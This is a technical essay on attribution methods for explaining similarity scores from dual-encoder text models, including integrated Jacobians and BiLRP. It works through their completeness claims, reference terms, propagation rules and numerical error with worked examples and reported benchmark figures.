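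A Jacobian is the table of derivatives of every output entry with respect to every input entry. Averaging it along the straight line from the reference to the text gives the integrated Jacobian,

$$J^a_{ki}=\int_0^1\frac{\partial g_k}{\partial x_i}\big(r_a+\alpha(a-r_a)\big)\,d\alpha,$$

and likewise $J^b$ for the second text. The attribution matrix is then

$$A_{ij}=(a-r_a)_i\Big(\sum_k J^a_{ki}J^b_{kj}\Big)(b-r_b)_j,\qquad \sum_{i,j}A_{ij}=\Delta.$$

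Here $i$ and $j$ still index single numbers, not tokens. A text of ten tokens with 768 numbers each has 7,680 entries, so two such texts give a matrix of about 59 million cells. Since the cells are additive, we can sum the cells for each pair of tokens to get a 10 × 10 matrix.

There is a quicker way to see what the method does. Multiplying out confirms that

$$\Delta=\big(g(a)-g(r_a)\big)^{\top}\big(h(b)-h(r_b)\big).$$

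Integrated gradients divide each bracket among the tokens of its text, one embedding entry at a time, so each token gets a vector. The cell for two tokens is the dot product of their vectors, $g_{\leftarrow i}^{\top}h_{\leftarrow j}$ in the earlier notation. So integrated Jacobians and DecompX end with the same multiplication and differ only in how they divide each embedding.

### Why skip connections need no rule of their own

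A layer with a skip connection computes $y=x+F(x)$, where $F$ is the attention or feed-forward block. Its derivative is $I+F'(x)$, and the identity matrix $I$ is the skip path. For two such layers, the chain rule gives

$$(I+F_2')(I+F_1')=I+F_1'+F_2'+F_2'F_1'.$$

The four terms correspond to the four routes from input to output: past both blocks, through the first only, through the second only, and through both. The skip path has weight one because a change in $x$ passes along it unaltered, so no weight has to be chosen, whereas rollout fixes it at one half. The sizes of $F_1'$ and $F_2'$ determine how much the other routes matter. The terms are signed matrices, so routes can cancel. Automatic differentiation computes the product without listing the routes, however many layers there are.

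The same derivative also passes through the steps that DecompX freezes. These include the queries and keys, so a token's attribution can reflect its effect on the attention weights, and the standard deviation in layer normalisation. Moeller and colleagues generalised the method to any differentiable dual encoder. They report that a new architecture needs only one small added function, a hook that inserts the interpolated vectors into the forward pass.

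Differentiating everything still does not guarantee a sensible division. In the earlier example, a unit receives +1 from "good" and −3 from "not", and DecompX gave both words zero. If both contributions grow in proportion from zero, the unit's input at step $\alpha$ is $-2\alpha$. This is never positive, so the unit's output and derivative are zero at every step, and integrated gradients also give both words zero.

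The steps also give the encoder inputs that no text could produce, such as a vector halfway between padding and "coffee", so the attributions depend partly on how the encoder behaves on such inputs. Möller and colleagues suggest that a variant by Sanyal and Ren (2021), which keeps the path near real words, might improve the method.

### The exact version

For the matrix to add up to $f(a,b)$, the other three terms of $\Delta$ must be zero. They would be if the encoder mapped the reference to the zero vector, but it is hard to find an input that an ordinary encoder maps there. Möller and colleagues therefore make the reference's embedding zero by subtracting it from every embedding, so that $e(x)=e'(x)-e'(r)$, where $e'$ is the original encoder.

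Subtracting a constant $c$ doesn't change the derivatives, so this shift alone leaves every cell of a dot-product matrix unchanged. It does change the score, since $(u-c)^{\top}(v-c)$ generally differs from $u^{\top}v$. Möller and colleagues fine-tune the shifted encoder so that its new scores are useful. This is the main drawback of the exact version, because its matrices explain the fine-tuned encoder and not the one a search company already uses and wants to understand when it returns a document.

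Cosine similarity raises another problem because it divides each vector by its length, and the zero vector's length is zero. The 2023 paper avoided this by scoring pairs with the plain dot product. The table shows how much the changes reduce performance on the STS benchmark, a collection of sentence pairs with human similarity ratings. The figures are rank correlations between the model's scores and the ratings, times 100, after fine-tuning with or without the changes.

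| Starting model | Unchanged, cosine | Changed, cosine | Changed, dot product |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPNet sentence encoder | 87.6 | 85.9 | 82.6 |
| DistilRoBERTa sentence encoder | 86.3 | 85.7 | 80.7 |
| MPNet language model | 86.3 | 85.1 | 80.4 |
| DistilRoBERTa language model | 84.6 | 80.4 | 73.4 |
| RoBERTa language model | 86.1 | 77.7 | 68.8 |

Möller and colleagues call the drop modest, citing the 1.7 points between the first two columns for the best model. But the matrix divides up the dot product, and that model's dot product reaches only 82.6, so getting a score that matches its explanation means losing five points.

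Möller, Nikolaev and Padó (2024), in *Approximate Attributions for Off-the-Shelf Siamese Transformers*, returned to cosine similarity. They argue that the program evaluates only a finite number of points on the path, the nearest of which is one step away from the reference, so it never normalises the zero vector.

This avoids the undefined operation, but whether the matrix still adds up to the cosine depends on when we divide by length. Consider an embedding with a single entry, $e(x)=x$, and the reference 0. If we divide before differentiating, the function we differentiate is 1 for every positive $x$. Its derivative is 0 at every step, so the matrix for two positive inputs adds up to 0, although their cosine is 1. Taking smaller steps doesn't help, because the whole change happens at the reference, which the steps leave out. If we instead compute the matrix for the undivided embeddings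 and then divide it by the lengths of the two final embeddings, the total is exactly the cosine, but this holds the lengths constant, as DecompX does.

The 2024 paper does not specify which procedure it follows, and only the second guarantees the exact total it claims. Anyone using the method can check their own software by comparing the total with the cosine for a few pairs.

With cosine restored, the shift barely lowers the benchmark score. The shifted encoder scored 87.5 after fine-tuning, against 87.8 for an encoder trained the same way without the shift, and the difference was not statistically significant. The 2023 configuration, also measured by cosine, scored 86.0, and the encoder scored 83.4 before any fine-tuning. These results cover only sentence similarity, so a shifted encoder might still lose accuracy when used for search.

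### Steps, layers and numerical error

In practice, an average over $N$ evenly spaced points approximates each integral, so the total differs slightly from its target. Möller and colleagues measured this error for paths that start at different layers. Attributing to layer 9, for example, means treating that layer's vectors as the input, although each already contains context from other words.

For the MPNet encoder, the error at layer 9 was about 0.005 with 50 steps. At layer 7, reaching an error of 0.002 took 1,000 steps. At shallower layers, the error had not started to converge at 2,500 steps, the most that the implementation and hardware allowed. In RoBERTa, which is just as deep, the error converged at every layer and fell to about 0.01 for the input tokens. In the smaller DistilRoBERTa, it converged quickly at every layer. The method can therefore attribute the score to input tokens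 with a small error in some encoders, but only to intermediate layers in others, and one has to measure the error to find out which.

The method takes a lot of computation because every step needs a forward pass through the encoder and a backward pass for each entry of the embedding. Attributing to a deeper layer shortens the backward passes and reduces the number of steps. Attribution to the input is possible in principle, since the error must vanish as $N$ grows, but Möller and colleagues (2024) report that accurate attributions to shallow layers were still out of reach with their resources.

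A small error in the total also does not guarantee that the individual cells are accurate, because the matrix for two ordinary sentences has a hundred or more cells, and their errors can cancel when summed. Doubling $N$ and checking whether the individual cells change would be a stricter test.

The crudest setting is a single step with a reference of zero, which multiplies each input by its derivative at the text itself. Moeller and colleagues show that this is equivalent to Interaction-CAM (Sammani and colleagues, 2023). It is also the same formula as Hessian × Product, which gave spurious negative values in Eberle and colleagues' digit-matching test. More steps usually improve on it, but not always. In a network of rectifier units without biases, the derivatives do not change along a straight line from zero, so 2,500 steps give the same matrix as one, including any spurious negative values.

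### Unmodified models and the extra 1

To explain an encoder as it stands, one has to accept reference terms that do not vanish. A sentence and a row of padding should have a cosine near 0. Two rows of padding, however, have nearly the same embedding and a cosine near 1. For an unmodified encoder, Möller and colleagues therefore arrive in 2024 at

$$\sum_{i,j}A_{ij}\approx f(a,b)+1.$$

They give the terms for one pair of sentences, one about a dog chasing a kitten in a yard and the other about a dog running after a cat in a garden. The fine-tuned encoder without the shift scored the pair 0.703. The two sentences had cosines of 0.030 and 0.051 with their paddings, and the cosine between the paddings was 0.987. The matrix must therefore add up to $0.703-0.030-0.051+0.987=1.609$, more than twice the score it is supposed to explain.

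The extra 1 comes from using the same encoder and the same kind of reference on both sides. For captions and photographs, the references are padding and a black image. Moeller and colleagues assume that their similarity is near 0, which would make the extra 1 disappear. A search engine with separate encoders for queries and documents could fall anywhere between these two cases. Computing the reference terms takes only one additional embedding per text, so there is little reason to assume their values.

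Across the benchmark's test sentences, 85.8% of the cosines with padding were within 0.1 of zero, as the approximation assumes. But each pair involves two such cosines. If they were independent, both would be that small in about 74% of pairs, which would leave many pairs where the approximation is doubtful. The cosine between the two paddings was below 0.9 in only 6.7% of cases, so the extra 1 is almost always present.

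Möller and colleagues then compared approximate matrices from the unshifted encoder with exact ones from the shifted encoder, after identical training. At layer 11, the average rank correlation between the cells was 0.81 for pairs scoring above 0.75. For pairs scoring above 0.5, it was 0.60 at layer 10 and 0.40 at layer 9. Agreement was also worse for dissimilar sentences, as expected from the formula. The padding supplies about half of the total when the score is 0.9 and ten elevenths when it is 0.1.

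Rank correlation may be too harsh a measure, because it counts the order of many tiny cells that readers would ignore. The two matrices agreed more closely on their largest cells. They shared about nine of their ten largest cells at layer 11, and between seven and eight at layer 8 (the average Jaccard coefficients, which divide the number of shared cells by the number of cells on either list, were 0.83 and 0.60). A reader who looks only at the largest cells would often reach the same conclusion from either matrix. However, Möller and colleagues chose layer 9 as their working layer, where an approximate matrix orders the full set of cells quite differently from an exact one.

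This experiment compares two sets of trained weights as well as two methods. The encoders might match words differently, in which case both matrices could be right. The approximate matrix decomposes $\Delta$ exactly for its own encoder, apart from numerical error, and is approximate only when read as a decomposition of the score.

Möller and colleagues note that one cannot tell beforehand how the reference terms spread over the cells. One can measure it afterwards, though. Let $\rho$ be the normalised embedding of the padding, and suppose that it is the same for both texts. The token vectors of $a$ add up to its embedding minus $\rho$, so their components along $\rho$ add up to $f(a,r)-1$, or roughly −1. The same holds for $b$, and the product of the two sums supplies the extra 1. If we remove the component along $\rho$ from every token's vector before multiplying, the new matrix adds up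 to

$$f(a,b)-f(a,r)\,f(b,r).$$

This is within 0.01 of the score whenever both cosines with padding are within 0.1 of zero. The projection corrects the total, but it would take an experiment to show whether it also brings the cells closer to those of an exact model.

Current software uses the approximate version. *Similar, but why?* (Opitz, Michail and colleagues, 2026) introduces a Python package that computes these matrices for off-the-shelf encoders, and describes the sum of the cells as approximating the similarity score. In the paper's example, an English and a German sentence have a cosine of 0.82, so by the 2024 formula the raw cells should add up to about 1.8, unless the software removes the reference part. Raw matrices tend to be flat and hard to read, and the package can convert them into yes-or-no links between words, which are easier to read. One option links two words only if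 each has its highest attribution with the other. The links no longer add up to the score, so completeness can't be used to justify them.

### Different matrices, same total

The 2023 paper bases its claim of provable correctness on the attributions adding up to the score. An even split of the score would also pass this test, though nobody would seriously propose it. A more serious problem is that integrated Jacobians belong to a large family of methods that follow the model's derivatives from the reference to the text, and all of them produce the right total.

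Suppose an encoder takes one number from each of two tokens and outputs their product, $x_1x_2$. The reference is $(0,0)$ and the text is $(2,3)$, so the output rises from 0 to 6. On the straight path from the reference to the text, the inputs at step $\alpha$ are $(2\alpha,3\alpha)$. The derivative with respect to $x_1$ is $x_2=3\alpha$, which averages 1.5, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives token 1 an attribution of 3. Token 2 also gets 3, because its derivative averages 1 and is multiplied by a distance of 3.

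Now change $x_1$ first and $x_2$ afterwards. While $x_1$ rises from 0 to 2, $x_2$ is still 0 and so is the output, so token 1 gets nothing. Token 2 then raises the output from 0 to 6 and gets everything. A different reference changes the result too, even one for which the output is also 0:

| Reference and path | Token 1 | Token 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| From (0,0), straight line | 3 | 3 | 6 |
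| From (0,0), token 1 first | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| From (0,0), token 2 first | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| From (0,1), straight line | 4 | 2 | 6 |

If the other text is a single token with embedding 1 and reference 0, each row of the table is a complete pair matrix for a score of 6. By the 2023 argument, all four matrices would be provably correct. Setting either token to 0 would lower the score by 6, but no complete attribution can give both tokens 6, because the total would be 12.

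The choice of path can also hide an interaction. For the unit that receives +1 from "good" and −3 from "not", the straight path gave both words 0. If the path adds "good" first, the output rises to 1, and adding "not" brings it back to 0, so their attributions are +1 and −1. Both paths give attributions that add up to the correct total of 0, but only the second shows that "not" cancelled "good".

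All of this ambiguity arises inside the encoders. Once we divide each embedding among its tokens, the dot product determines every cell, and the path we choose for one text does not affect how we divide the other text's embedding.

The case for integrated gradients rests on further properties, or axioms, that narrow the choice. We can check from the formula that integrated gradients satisfies them. An input that never affects the output gets zero, which rules out the even split. The attributions for a sum of two functions are the sums of their attributions. Two networks that give the same output for every input get the same attributions, however their layers differ. Changing one token at a time also satisfies these axioms, but symmetry excludes it. Symmetry requires two inputs to get equal shares if swapping them never changes the output and both have the same value and the same reference.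 If we rescale both inputs in the product example to run from 0 to 1, symmetry requires attributions of 3 and 3.

Even so, the axioms do not always determine a single attribution. Shapley values, which average over all orders of adding the inputs, satisfy them too. For the function $x_1^2x_2$ between $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$, the straight path attributes ⅔ to $x_1$ and ⅓ to $x_2$, while Shapley values attribute ½ to each. Bilodeau and colleagues mention a similar example by Sundararajan and Najmi, who remarked that it is unclear which answer is correct.

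The axiom about equivalent networks fits poorly with Jacovi and Goldberg's definition of faithfulness, which concerns the process behind an output. Two encoders could produce identical embeddings for all inputs even if one combines "not" with "good" in its second layer and the other does so in its tenth. Under the axiom, attribution to the input words must give both encoders the same matrix, so it cannot show where the combination happens. This is reasonable for someone who only wants to know which words matter, but it limits what "what the model used" can mean.

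Attributions to different layers of one encoder can differ even though they split the same scores, so the total gives no reason to prefer one over another. In the 2023 experiments, Möller and colleagues attributed the MPNet encoder's scores to layer 11 and to the output layer. With layer 11, 38% of the cells were negative, compared with about 5% with the output layer. In one example, the layer-11 matrix showed the word "poorly" lowering the score, but the output-layer matrix showed no such effect.

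Completeness also applies only to the whole matrix, whereas people tend to read the few largest cells. Möller and colleagues added up the cells in descending order of absolute size. The top 5% accounted for 77% of the score on average, but with a standard deviation of 133 percentage points. For many pairs, the sum of the largest cells is therefore far from the actual score, and the remaining cells make up the difference. They had to include 78% of all cells to bring the standard deviation below 5%.

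In their 2024 paper, Möller and colleagues found that the positive cells alone sometimes added up to more than the highest possible total, which is 1 for the exact version and 2 for the approximate one. This happened far more often with the unmodified encoder. They conclude that negative attributions are not entirely reliable even in the exact version. The sums alone do not establish this, since an encoder might well overcount matching words and then subtract the excess. Completeness cannot settle the question either, because a large positive artefact and a large negative one that cancel out leave the total unchanged.

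### What the impossibility theorem adds

Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem about complete and linear methods concerns single inputs, but it is also relevant to pair matrices. If we fix one token $j$ of the second text and its vector $h_{\leftarrow j}$, the column for that token consists of the integrated gradients of a single-input function, $g(x)^{\top}h_{\leftarrow j}$. Each column is therefore complete and linear on its own, and the argument applies to it whenever the class of possible encoders is rich enough.

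The theorem treats the reading of an attribution as a statistical test. Someone sees the attribution of one feature and has to decide between two descriptions of the model near the input, for example that the output rises with the feature or that it falls. Sensitivity is the chance of accepting the second description when it is true, and specificity the chance of keeping the first when that is true, each taken over the least favourable model. For any complete and linear method,

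$$\text{specificity}+\text{sensitivity}\le 1.$$

Tossing a coin reaches the same bound.

The proof requires the reference to lie outside the neighbourhood of the input being studied. A complete method's attribution also depends on the model's behaviour outside that neighbourhood, so one can keep any behaviour near the input fixed and change the function farther away to produce any chosen attribution value. A model that is increasing near the input and one that is decreasing there can therefore receive the same attribution. The proof also requires a class of models that can represent simple piecewise linear functions, as ReLU networks can.

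Bilodeau and colleagues also average over models. They take the functions $ax^n-x$, with $a$ drawn from a normal distribution, and use the sign of a complete and linear attribution to infer whether the function increases or decreases at $x=1$. For a range of references, the sign is wrong between 25% and 50% of the time.

They trained ten networks on each dataset and tested whether attribution methods could predict if raising a feature would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to the feature at all. Integrated gradients and SHAP, a method based on Shapley values, were near chance in almost every case. Plain gradients did much better on some of the tabular datasets, as one would expect for questions about small changes, but no method did much better than chance on images. A reference with all features at their minimum generally worked better than one with all features at zero,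 but a user could not have learned this from the data in advance.

None of these experiments used text, and trained encoders are a small and unusual part of the class that the theorem covers. Training may make the attributions of text encoders more informative than the worst case, but experiments would have to show this, because completeness does not. Moeller and colleagues accept this in their later work on captions and photographs, where they cite the theorem and write that their attributions should not count as "guaranteed robust and faithful explanations", a clear retreat from the 2023 claim.

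Other theoretical work has mostly extended the negative result. Bilodeau and colleagues assume that the model can be complicated, but *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that attributions to single features fail even for very simple functions with one group of correlated features. *Sum-of-Parts* also proves a positive result for attributions to groups of features. For text, this favours treating "not good" as one unit. A pair matrix allows this after the fact by adding up rows, but adding rows does not correct a poor division of the score. The paper also says that Bilodeau and colleagues offer no clear way forward, which is a little unfair because they recommend querying the model directly and calculate how many queries this takes. For ten features and a model whose output cannot change faster than its inputs, roughly 20,000 evaluations detect a 1% effect of a 5% change more than 90% of the time.

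*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete at once if equally good models rely on different members of a correlated group. "Complete" must mean something other than adding up to the score here, because a ranking has no sum. Texts are full of correlated words, since a document about coffee will probably also mention cups and beans. Retraining an encoder could change which of these words it relies on without changing its accuracy, and a faithful attribution would then have to change too.

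More encouragingly, *On the Connection between Game-Theoretic Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) proves that, under certain conditions, Shapley-based attributions are equivalent to counting how often each feature changes in counterfactuals, which are altered inputs that change the model's output. The work it builds on uses these counterfactuals, rather than a neutral input, as the reference.

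The same idea suits integrated Jacobians. To ask why "The coffee was good" matches a review better than "The coffee was bad" does, we can make the second sentence the reference for the first and keep padding as the reference for the review. If each adjective is a single token, the two sentences differ at only one input position. Every row of the matrix is then zero except the row for "good", and that row adds up to

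$$\big[f(a,b)-f(a',b)\big]-\big[f(a,r_b)-f(a',r_b)\big],$$

where $a'$ is the sentence with "bad". The second bracket should be small, and the extra 1 no longer appears because no padding meets padding. The total is now close to the actual change in score from swapping the word, which two runs of the encoder would confirm, and the cells divide that change among the words of the review. That division still depends on the path through the review's encoder.

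## BiLRP and the rules for sending relevance backwards

BiLRP runs the encoder once on the actual text, then passes each number in the embedding back through the layers to the tokens. It doesn't use a reference input or a path, which affect the results of integrated Jacobians, but its results do depend on the rules for dividing a number among the units that produced it. These rules replace ordinary derivatives, which give poor attributions in deep networks.

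### Hessian × Product and its noise

Hessian × Product does the same job with ordinary derivatives. Eberle and colleagues derive it from a Taylor expansion, which approximates a function by its value, slopes and curvatures at a chosen point. They choose a point at which both inputs have shrunk almost to zero. If the encoder is positively homogeneous, meaning that doubling the input doubles the embedding, the only terms left are those that join an entry of one text to an entry of the other:

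$$R_{ij}=a_i\,b_j\,\frac{\partial^2 s}{\partial a_i\,\partial b_j}=\sum_k\Big(a_i\frac{\partial g_k}{\partial a_i}\Big)\Big(b_j\frac{\partial h_k}{\partial b_j}\Big).$$

As before, $a_i$ and $b_j$ are single numbers, and we add up the cells for each pair of tokens. A pair gets a high value if both entries are large and the score depends on them jointly.

In the second form, the curvature is a sum of products of first derivatives, so noise in one text's derivatives multiplies the noise in the other's. Eberle and colleagues point to a "shattering effect" in deep networks, which makes derivatives larger, more variable and less informative with every added layer.

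An extreme example is a layer that takes a number $x$ between 0 and 1 and returns $2x$ if $x$ is below one half and $2-2x$ otherwise. Two rectifier units can compute this. After ten such layers the output still lies between 0 and 1, but the slope is either 1,024 or −1,024 and changes sign about a thousand times as $x$ goes from 0 to 1. At $x=0.7$, the input times the derivative has a magnitude of about 717. If both texts have this value, Hessian × Product gives the pair a relevance of more than 500,000, although the score can't exceed 1. Trained encoders are much less extreme, but the example shows that a correct derivative can carry almost no information about the output.

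Transformers also break the assumption behind the derivation. Doubling the input of a layer normalisation leaves its output unchanged, apart from the effect of a tiny stabilising constant. Multiplying each input entry by its derivative and adding up the results therefore gives almost zero, whatever the output was, so the attributions can't add up to the score.

### One pass for each number in the embedding

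Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Bach and colleagues introduced in 2015 for classifiers, starts from an output value and calls it relevance. Each unit $v$ then hands its relevance $R_v$ to the units below in proportion to their contributions $q_{uv}$:

$$R_u=\sum_v \frac{q_{uv}}{\sum_{u'}q_{u'v}}\,R_v.$$

The shares for each $v$ add up to one, so the total relevance stays the same from layer to layer. LRP papers call this conservation, and at the input it amounts to completeness.

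A similarity model has a whole embedding to explain, so BiLRP runs LRP once for each of its numbers. The pass that starts from $g_k(a)$ gives every token $i$ of the first text a relevance $r_{ik}$, and the pass from $h_k(b)$ gives every token $j$ of the second a relevance $r'_{jk}$. Multiplying every $r_{ik}$ by every $r'_{jk}$ produces a matrix for entry $k$ (the outer product of the two lists), and BiLRP adds up these matrices:

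$$R_{ij}=\sum_k r_{ik}\,r'_{jk}.$$

This is again a dot product of two vectors, one for each token, as in DecompX and integrated Jacobians. Opitz and colleagues describe both BiLRP and integrated Jacobians as products of two Jacobian-like matrices, which the two methods build differently.

If each embedding has $d$ numbers, a pair of texts takes $2d$ passes. For $d=768$ that is 1,536 passes, and Vasileiou and Eberle report that these took around two minutes on a graphics card with 12 GB of memory. Running several passes at once is faster if they fit in memory. One can also store a text's relevance scores and reuse them for every pair that contains the text.

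Eberle and colleagues first derived BiLRP as a rule that sends relevance from pairs of units to pairs of units in the layer below. Computing it this way would require a table that grows with the square of the number of units, but they prove that the separate passes give exactly the same result. They sped up some of their image models by adding a layer that projects the embedding to fewer dimensions. The matrix then explains the score after projection, which may differ from the original.

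For networks of rectifier units, Eberle and colleagues' rule multiplies positive weights by $1+\gamma$ before computing each input's share of the relevance. Suppose two active units contribute 3 and −2 to a unit above that has a relevance of 1. With $\gamma=0$, their shares are 3 and −2. With $\gamma=1$, the contributions count as 6 and −2, so the shares are 1.5 and −0.5. Eberle and colleagues prove that setting $\gamma=0$ reduces BiLRP to Hessian × Product, so its advantage in their digit-matching test came from this adjustment alone. Vasileiou and Eberle use $\gamma=0$ for text, so any improvement over Hessian × Product in their encoders must come from the rules for attention, normalisation and activations.

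### The rules for a transformer

Vasileiou and Eberle take the attention and normalisation rules from Ali and colleagues (2022). The rules change what the backward pass does at each step without changing the encoder's output, and each leaves something out of the attribution.

**Attention weights stay constant.** As in DecompX, a word then gets no credit for changing where the model attends.

Suppose a head divides its attention between "coffee", whose value is 1, and "tea", whose value is 0. The query comes entirely from a third word, "roasted", and gives "coffee" an attention score of 2.2 and "tea" a score of 0. The softmax function turns these scores into positive weights that add up to one, here 0.9 and 0.1, so the head outputs 0.9. Without "roasted", the query would be zero, the weights would be equal, and the output would be 0.5. The rule assigns all 0.9 to "coffee" and nothing to "roasted",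 although removing "roasted" would reduce the output by almost half.

This matters for similarity because many words affect the score by directing attention to other words. If an encoder uses "not" mainly to change what the position of "good" attends to, the row for "not" can contain almost no relevance even though the word changed the score.

The method treats the denominator in layer normalisation as a constant. This makes the step linear, so the total relevance is not lost. But like DecompX, the method misses the effect a word has by changing the spread of the vector's entries.

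**Activations pass relevance back in proportion to their output.** Each activation has one input and one output, so all the relevance goes to the input. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) calls this the identity rule and notes that early LRP implementations for transformers skipped the feed-forward blocks. The rule doesn't take the activation's slope into account. GELU, the activation function in BERT, has its minimum near an input of −0.75, where its output is −0.17 and its slope is zero. A small change to the input there would barely change the output, but the rule still passes all the relevance back.

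**Linear layers use the basic rule,** which divides relevance among the inputs in proportion to their contributions. You, Zeng and colleagues (2025) point out in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* that in a purely linear model without biases, each input's share is exactly the amount by which the output would fall if we removed that input. The rule loses nothing within the layer, but it takes the layer's inputs as given, so it doesn't account for whether removing one would have changed another.

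Vasileiou and Eberle applied all of these rules to their BERT-type models. For SGPT, an embedding model built on a left-to-right language model, they list only the attention and normalisation rules, so relevance presumably passes through its activation functions using the ordinary derivative. In the GELU example this derivative is zero, so the output of −0.17 would be missing from the total.

DecompX replaces each activation function with a straight line, which has the same effect as the identity rule. With all the rules in place, BiLRP therefore works backwards through the same linear network that DecompX without biases works through forwards, and the two should give the same matrix for the same encoder. The masking tests of DecompX on classifiers are therefore also indirect evidence about BiLRP.

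The direction does affect the amount of computation. One forward pass through the frozen network gives a token's contribution to all 768 entries of the embedding, so a ten-token sentence needs ten passes instead of 768. The backward direction has an advantage only when a text has more tokens than the embedding has entries, or when one wants to change the rules in ways that have no forward equivalent.

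### Relevance at a skip connection

A skip connection adds two vectors, so the basic rule applies with both weights equal to one. If the skip path carries 3 at some entry and the branch (the attention or feed-forward block) carries −2, their sum is 1, and one unit of relevance splits into $3/1 = 3$ for the skip path and $-2/1 = -2$ for the branch. If the branch carries −2.9 instead, the sum is 0.1, and the unit splits into 30 and −29. The scores add up to one in both cases, but paths that nearly cancel get large scores of opposite sign.

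The effect on the word scores depends on where the two paths lead. The skip path around an attention block leads back to the same position, while the branch leads mostly to other positions, so one word may get a large positive score and its neighbours large negative ones. A feed-forward block takes input only from its own position, so both shares return there and add up to 1 again (apart from biases), though the relevance may be distributed differently across the entries of that position's vector.

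These large scores aren't always artefacts. Under Vasileiou and Eberle's rules, a unit's relevance is its value times a coefficient that describes the frozen network above it, so a sum of 0.1 receives a tenth of the relevance of a sum of 1 with the same coefficient. If two paths contributed 3 and −2.9 to the sum of 0.1, they receive 30 and −29 times its relevance. This equals 3 and −2.9 times the coefficient, which matches their contributions. The scores become misleading when this rule is mixed with others that assign relevance on a different basis. If a rule higher up gives the same sum a relevance of 1, the paths receive 30 and −29, which no longer reflect their contributions.

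Boosting positive weights is no help at a skip connection, because both weights are positive and the factor $1+\gamma$ cancels. A common alternative is the ε-rule, which adds a small number ε to the size of the denominator. Other rules drop the signs. Otsuki, Iida and colleagues (2024), in *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation with Conservation Property for ResNet*, try equal halves and a split by absolute value, and Lee and Millan Arias (2025), in *Always Keep Your Promises*, use the absolute-value split at additions in their program DynamicLRP. For one unit of relevance and paths that carry 3 and −2, the rules give:

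| Rule | Skip path | Branch | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed contributions | 3 | −2 | 1 |
| Signed, with ε = 0.25 | 2.4 | −1.6 | 0.8 |
| Equal halves | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Absolute values | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1 |

In practice ε is much smaller than 0.25 and matters only when the sum is close to zero, where it can absorb much of the relevance. The unsigned rules keep every share between 0 and 1 and preserve the total, but they get the direction of the branch's contribution wrong. Removing the branch would raise the output from 1 to 3, yet the absolute-value rule gives it a positive share of 0.4. For a pair of texts, this could make a word that lowered the similarity appear to have raised it.

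Otsuki and colleagues tested these choices on ResNet-50, an image classifier. Their measure subtracts a deletion score from an insertion score, so higher is better. With relevance going through all skip connections, the absolute-value split scored 0.545 and equal halves scored 0.517. The absolute-value split dropped to 0.510 when no relevance went through the skip connections that copy their input unchanged. Sending relevance through these connections therefore helped, but the exact split mattered less than an unrelated step that rounds the final heat map to a few levels. In a separate comparison, that step raised the measure from 0.376 to 0.510. These tests didn't include the signed rule, so they don't show that dropping the signs is an improvement. The results may also not carry over to text, where opposition between words often matters.

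### How far the rules restore conservation

Eberle and colleagues proved conservation only for rectifier networks without biases. A transformer satisfies neither condition, so Vasileiou and Eberle tested conservation empirically on an SBERT encoder. For 300 samples from the STS benchmark, they compared the sum of the embedding's entries with the sum of the relevance that reached the input. The two sums were unrelated under Hessian × Product. Under BiLRP, they were linearly related but not equal, and the difference disappeared when the researchers set the model's biases to zero. BiLRP also did better than Hessian × Product in their perturbation tests and in recovering the matches of their noun-counting encoder.

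Biases don't come from any token, so the total relevance at the tokens can be too small or too large. If the inputs of a unit contribute 2 and its bias adds 1, the unit outputs 3 and the inputs receive only two thirds of the unit's relevance. If the bias is −1, the output is 1 and the inputs receive twice the unit's relevance.

We can write down the gap for a pair. Let $c$ and $c'$ be the parts of the two embeddings that come from biases. The matrix then adds up to $(g-c)^{\top}(h-c')$, which differs from the score by

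$$s-\sum_{i,j}R_{ij}=c^{\top}h+g^{\top}c'-c^{\top}c'.$$

Vasileiou and Eberle's check doesn't measure this quantity. It adds up the entries of one embedding with equal weight, so errors in different entries can cancel, while the similarity score weights each entry by the corresponding entry in the other text's embedding. The check also sets the biases to zero, which changes the encoder. It therefore confirms that the rules work but doesn't show how large the gap is for a particular pair in the original model. One can measure that gap by comparing the sum of the matrix with the dot product.

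Whether the gap counts as a failure depends partly on how biases are counted. Bach and colleagues treated each bias as an additional unit with its own relevance, so no relevance is lost. Drawings of the result can introduce a further gap. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024), which applies BiLRP to pairs of images, sums the relevance of pixel pairs into pairs of patches and leaves out patch pairs whose relevance is close to zero, so the lines drawn may not add up to the score even when the full matrix does.

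### Following relevance through the softmax

Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, object to holding the attention weights constant because this avoids the nonlinear part of attention instead of explaining it. Their method gives half of the relevance at the output of attention to the value vectors and half to the weights. The half for the weights then goes through the softmax, and the queries and keys share what comes out. If $z_i$ is an attention score, $w_i$ its weight after the softmax and $R_i$ the relevance of that weight, the score receives

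$$z_i\Big(R_i-w_i\sum_j R_j\Big).$$

The softmax step doesn't conserve relevance. If all scores are zero, it still produces equal weights, and Achtibat and colleagues argue that this default output acts like a bias and should absorb part of the relevance. They found that most attempts to enforce strict conservation here could make the results numerically unstable.

In the coffee example, the value of "coffee" receives 0.45, and its attention weight receives the other 0.45. Of that second 0.45, only about 0.10 passes back through the softmax and is divided between the key of "coffee" and the query from "roasted". The bias absorbs the remaining 0.35.

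| | coffee | roasted | tea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights held constant | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
| AttnLRP | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Fall in output when the word is removed | 0.90 | 0.40 | −0.10 |

AttnLRP gives "roasted" some credit but far too little, and it now understates "coffee" as well. The result also depends on shifting both scores by the same amount, which has no effect on the head. If the scores were 0 and −2.2 instead of 2.2 and 0, the weights would be the same, but the 0.05 for the key would move from "coffee" to "tea".

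You et al. found a similar problem with the rule for products. For $2\times3\times4=24$, splitting the relevance equally at each multiplication gives 6, 6 and 12 if the program starts with $2\times3$, but 12, 6 and 6 if it starts with $3\times4$, even though setting any one of the numbers to zero would lower the result by 24. An attribution may reasonably depend on a network's internal structure, but the order of multiplication is a programmer's choice, and there seems to be no reason for it to affect which words get credit.

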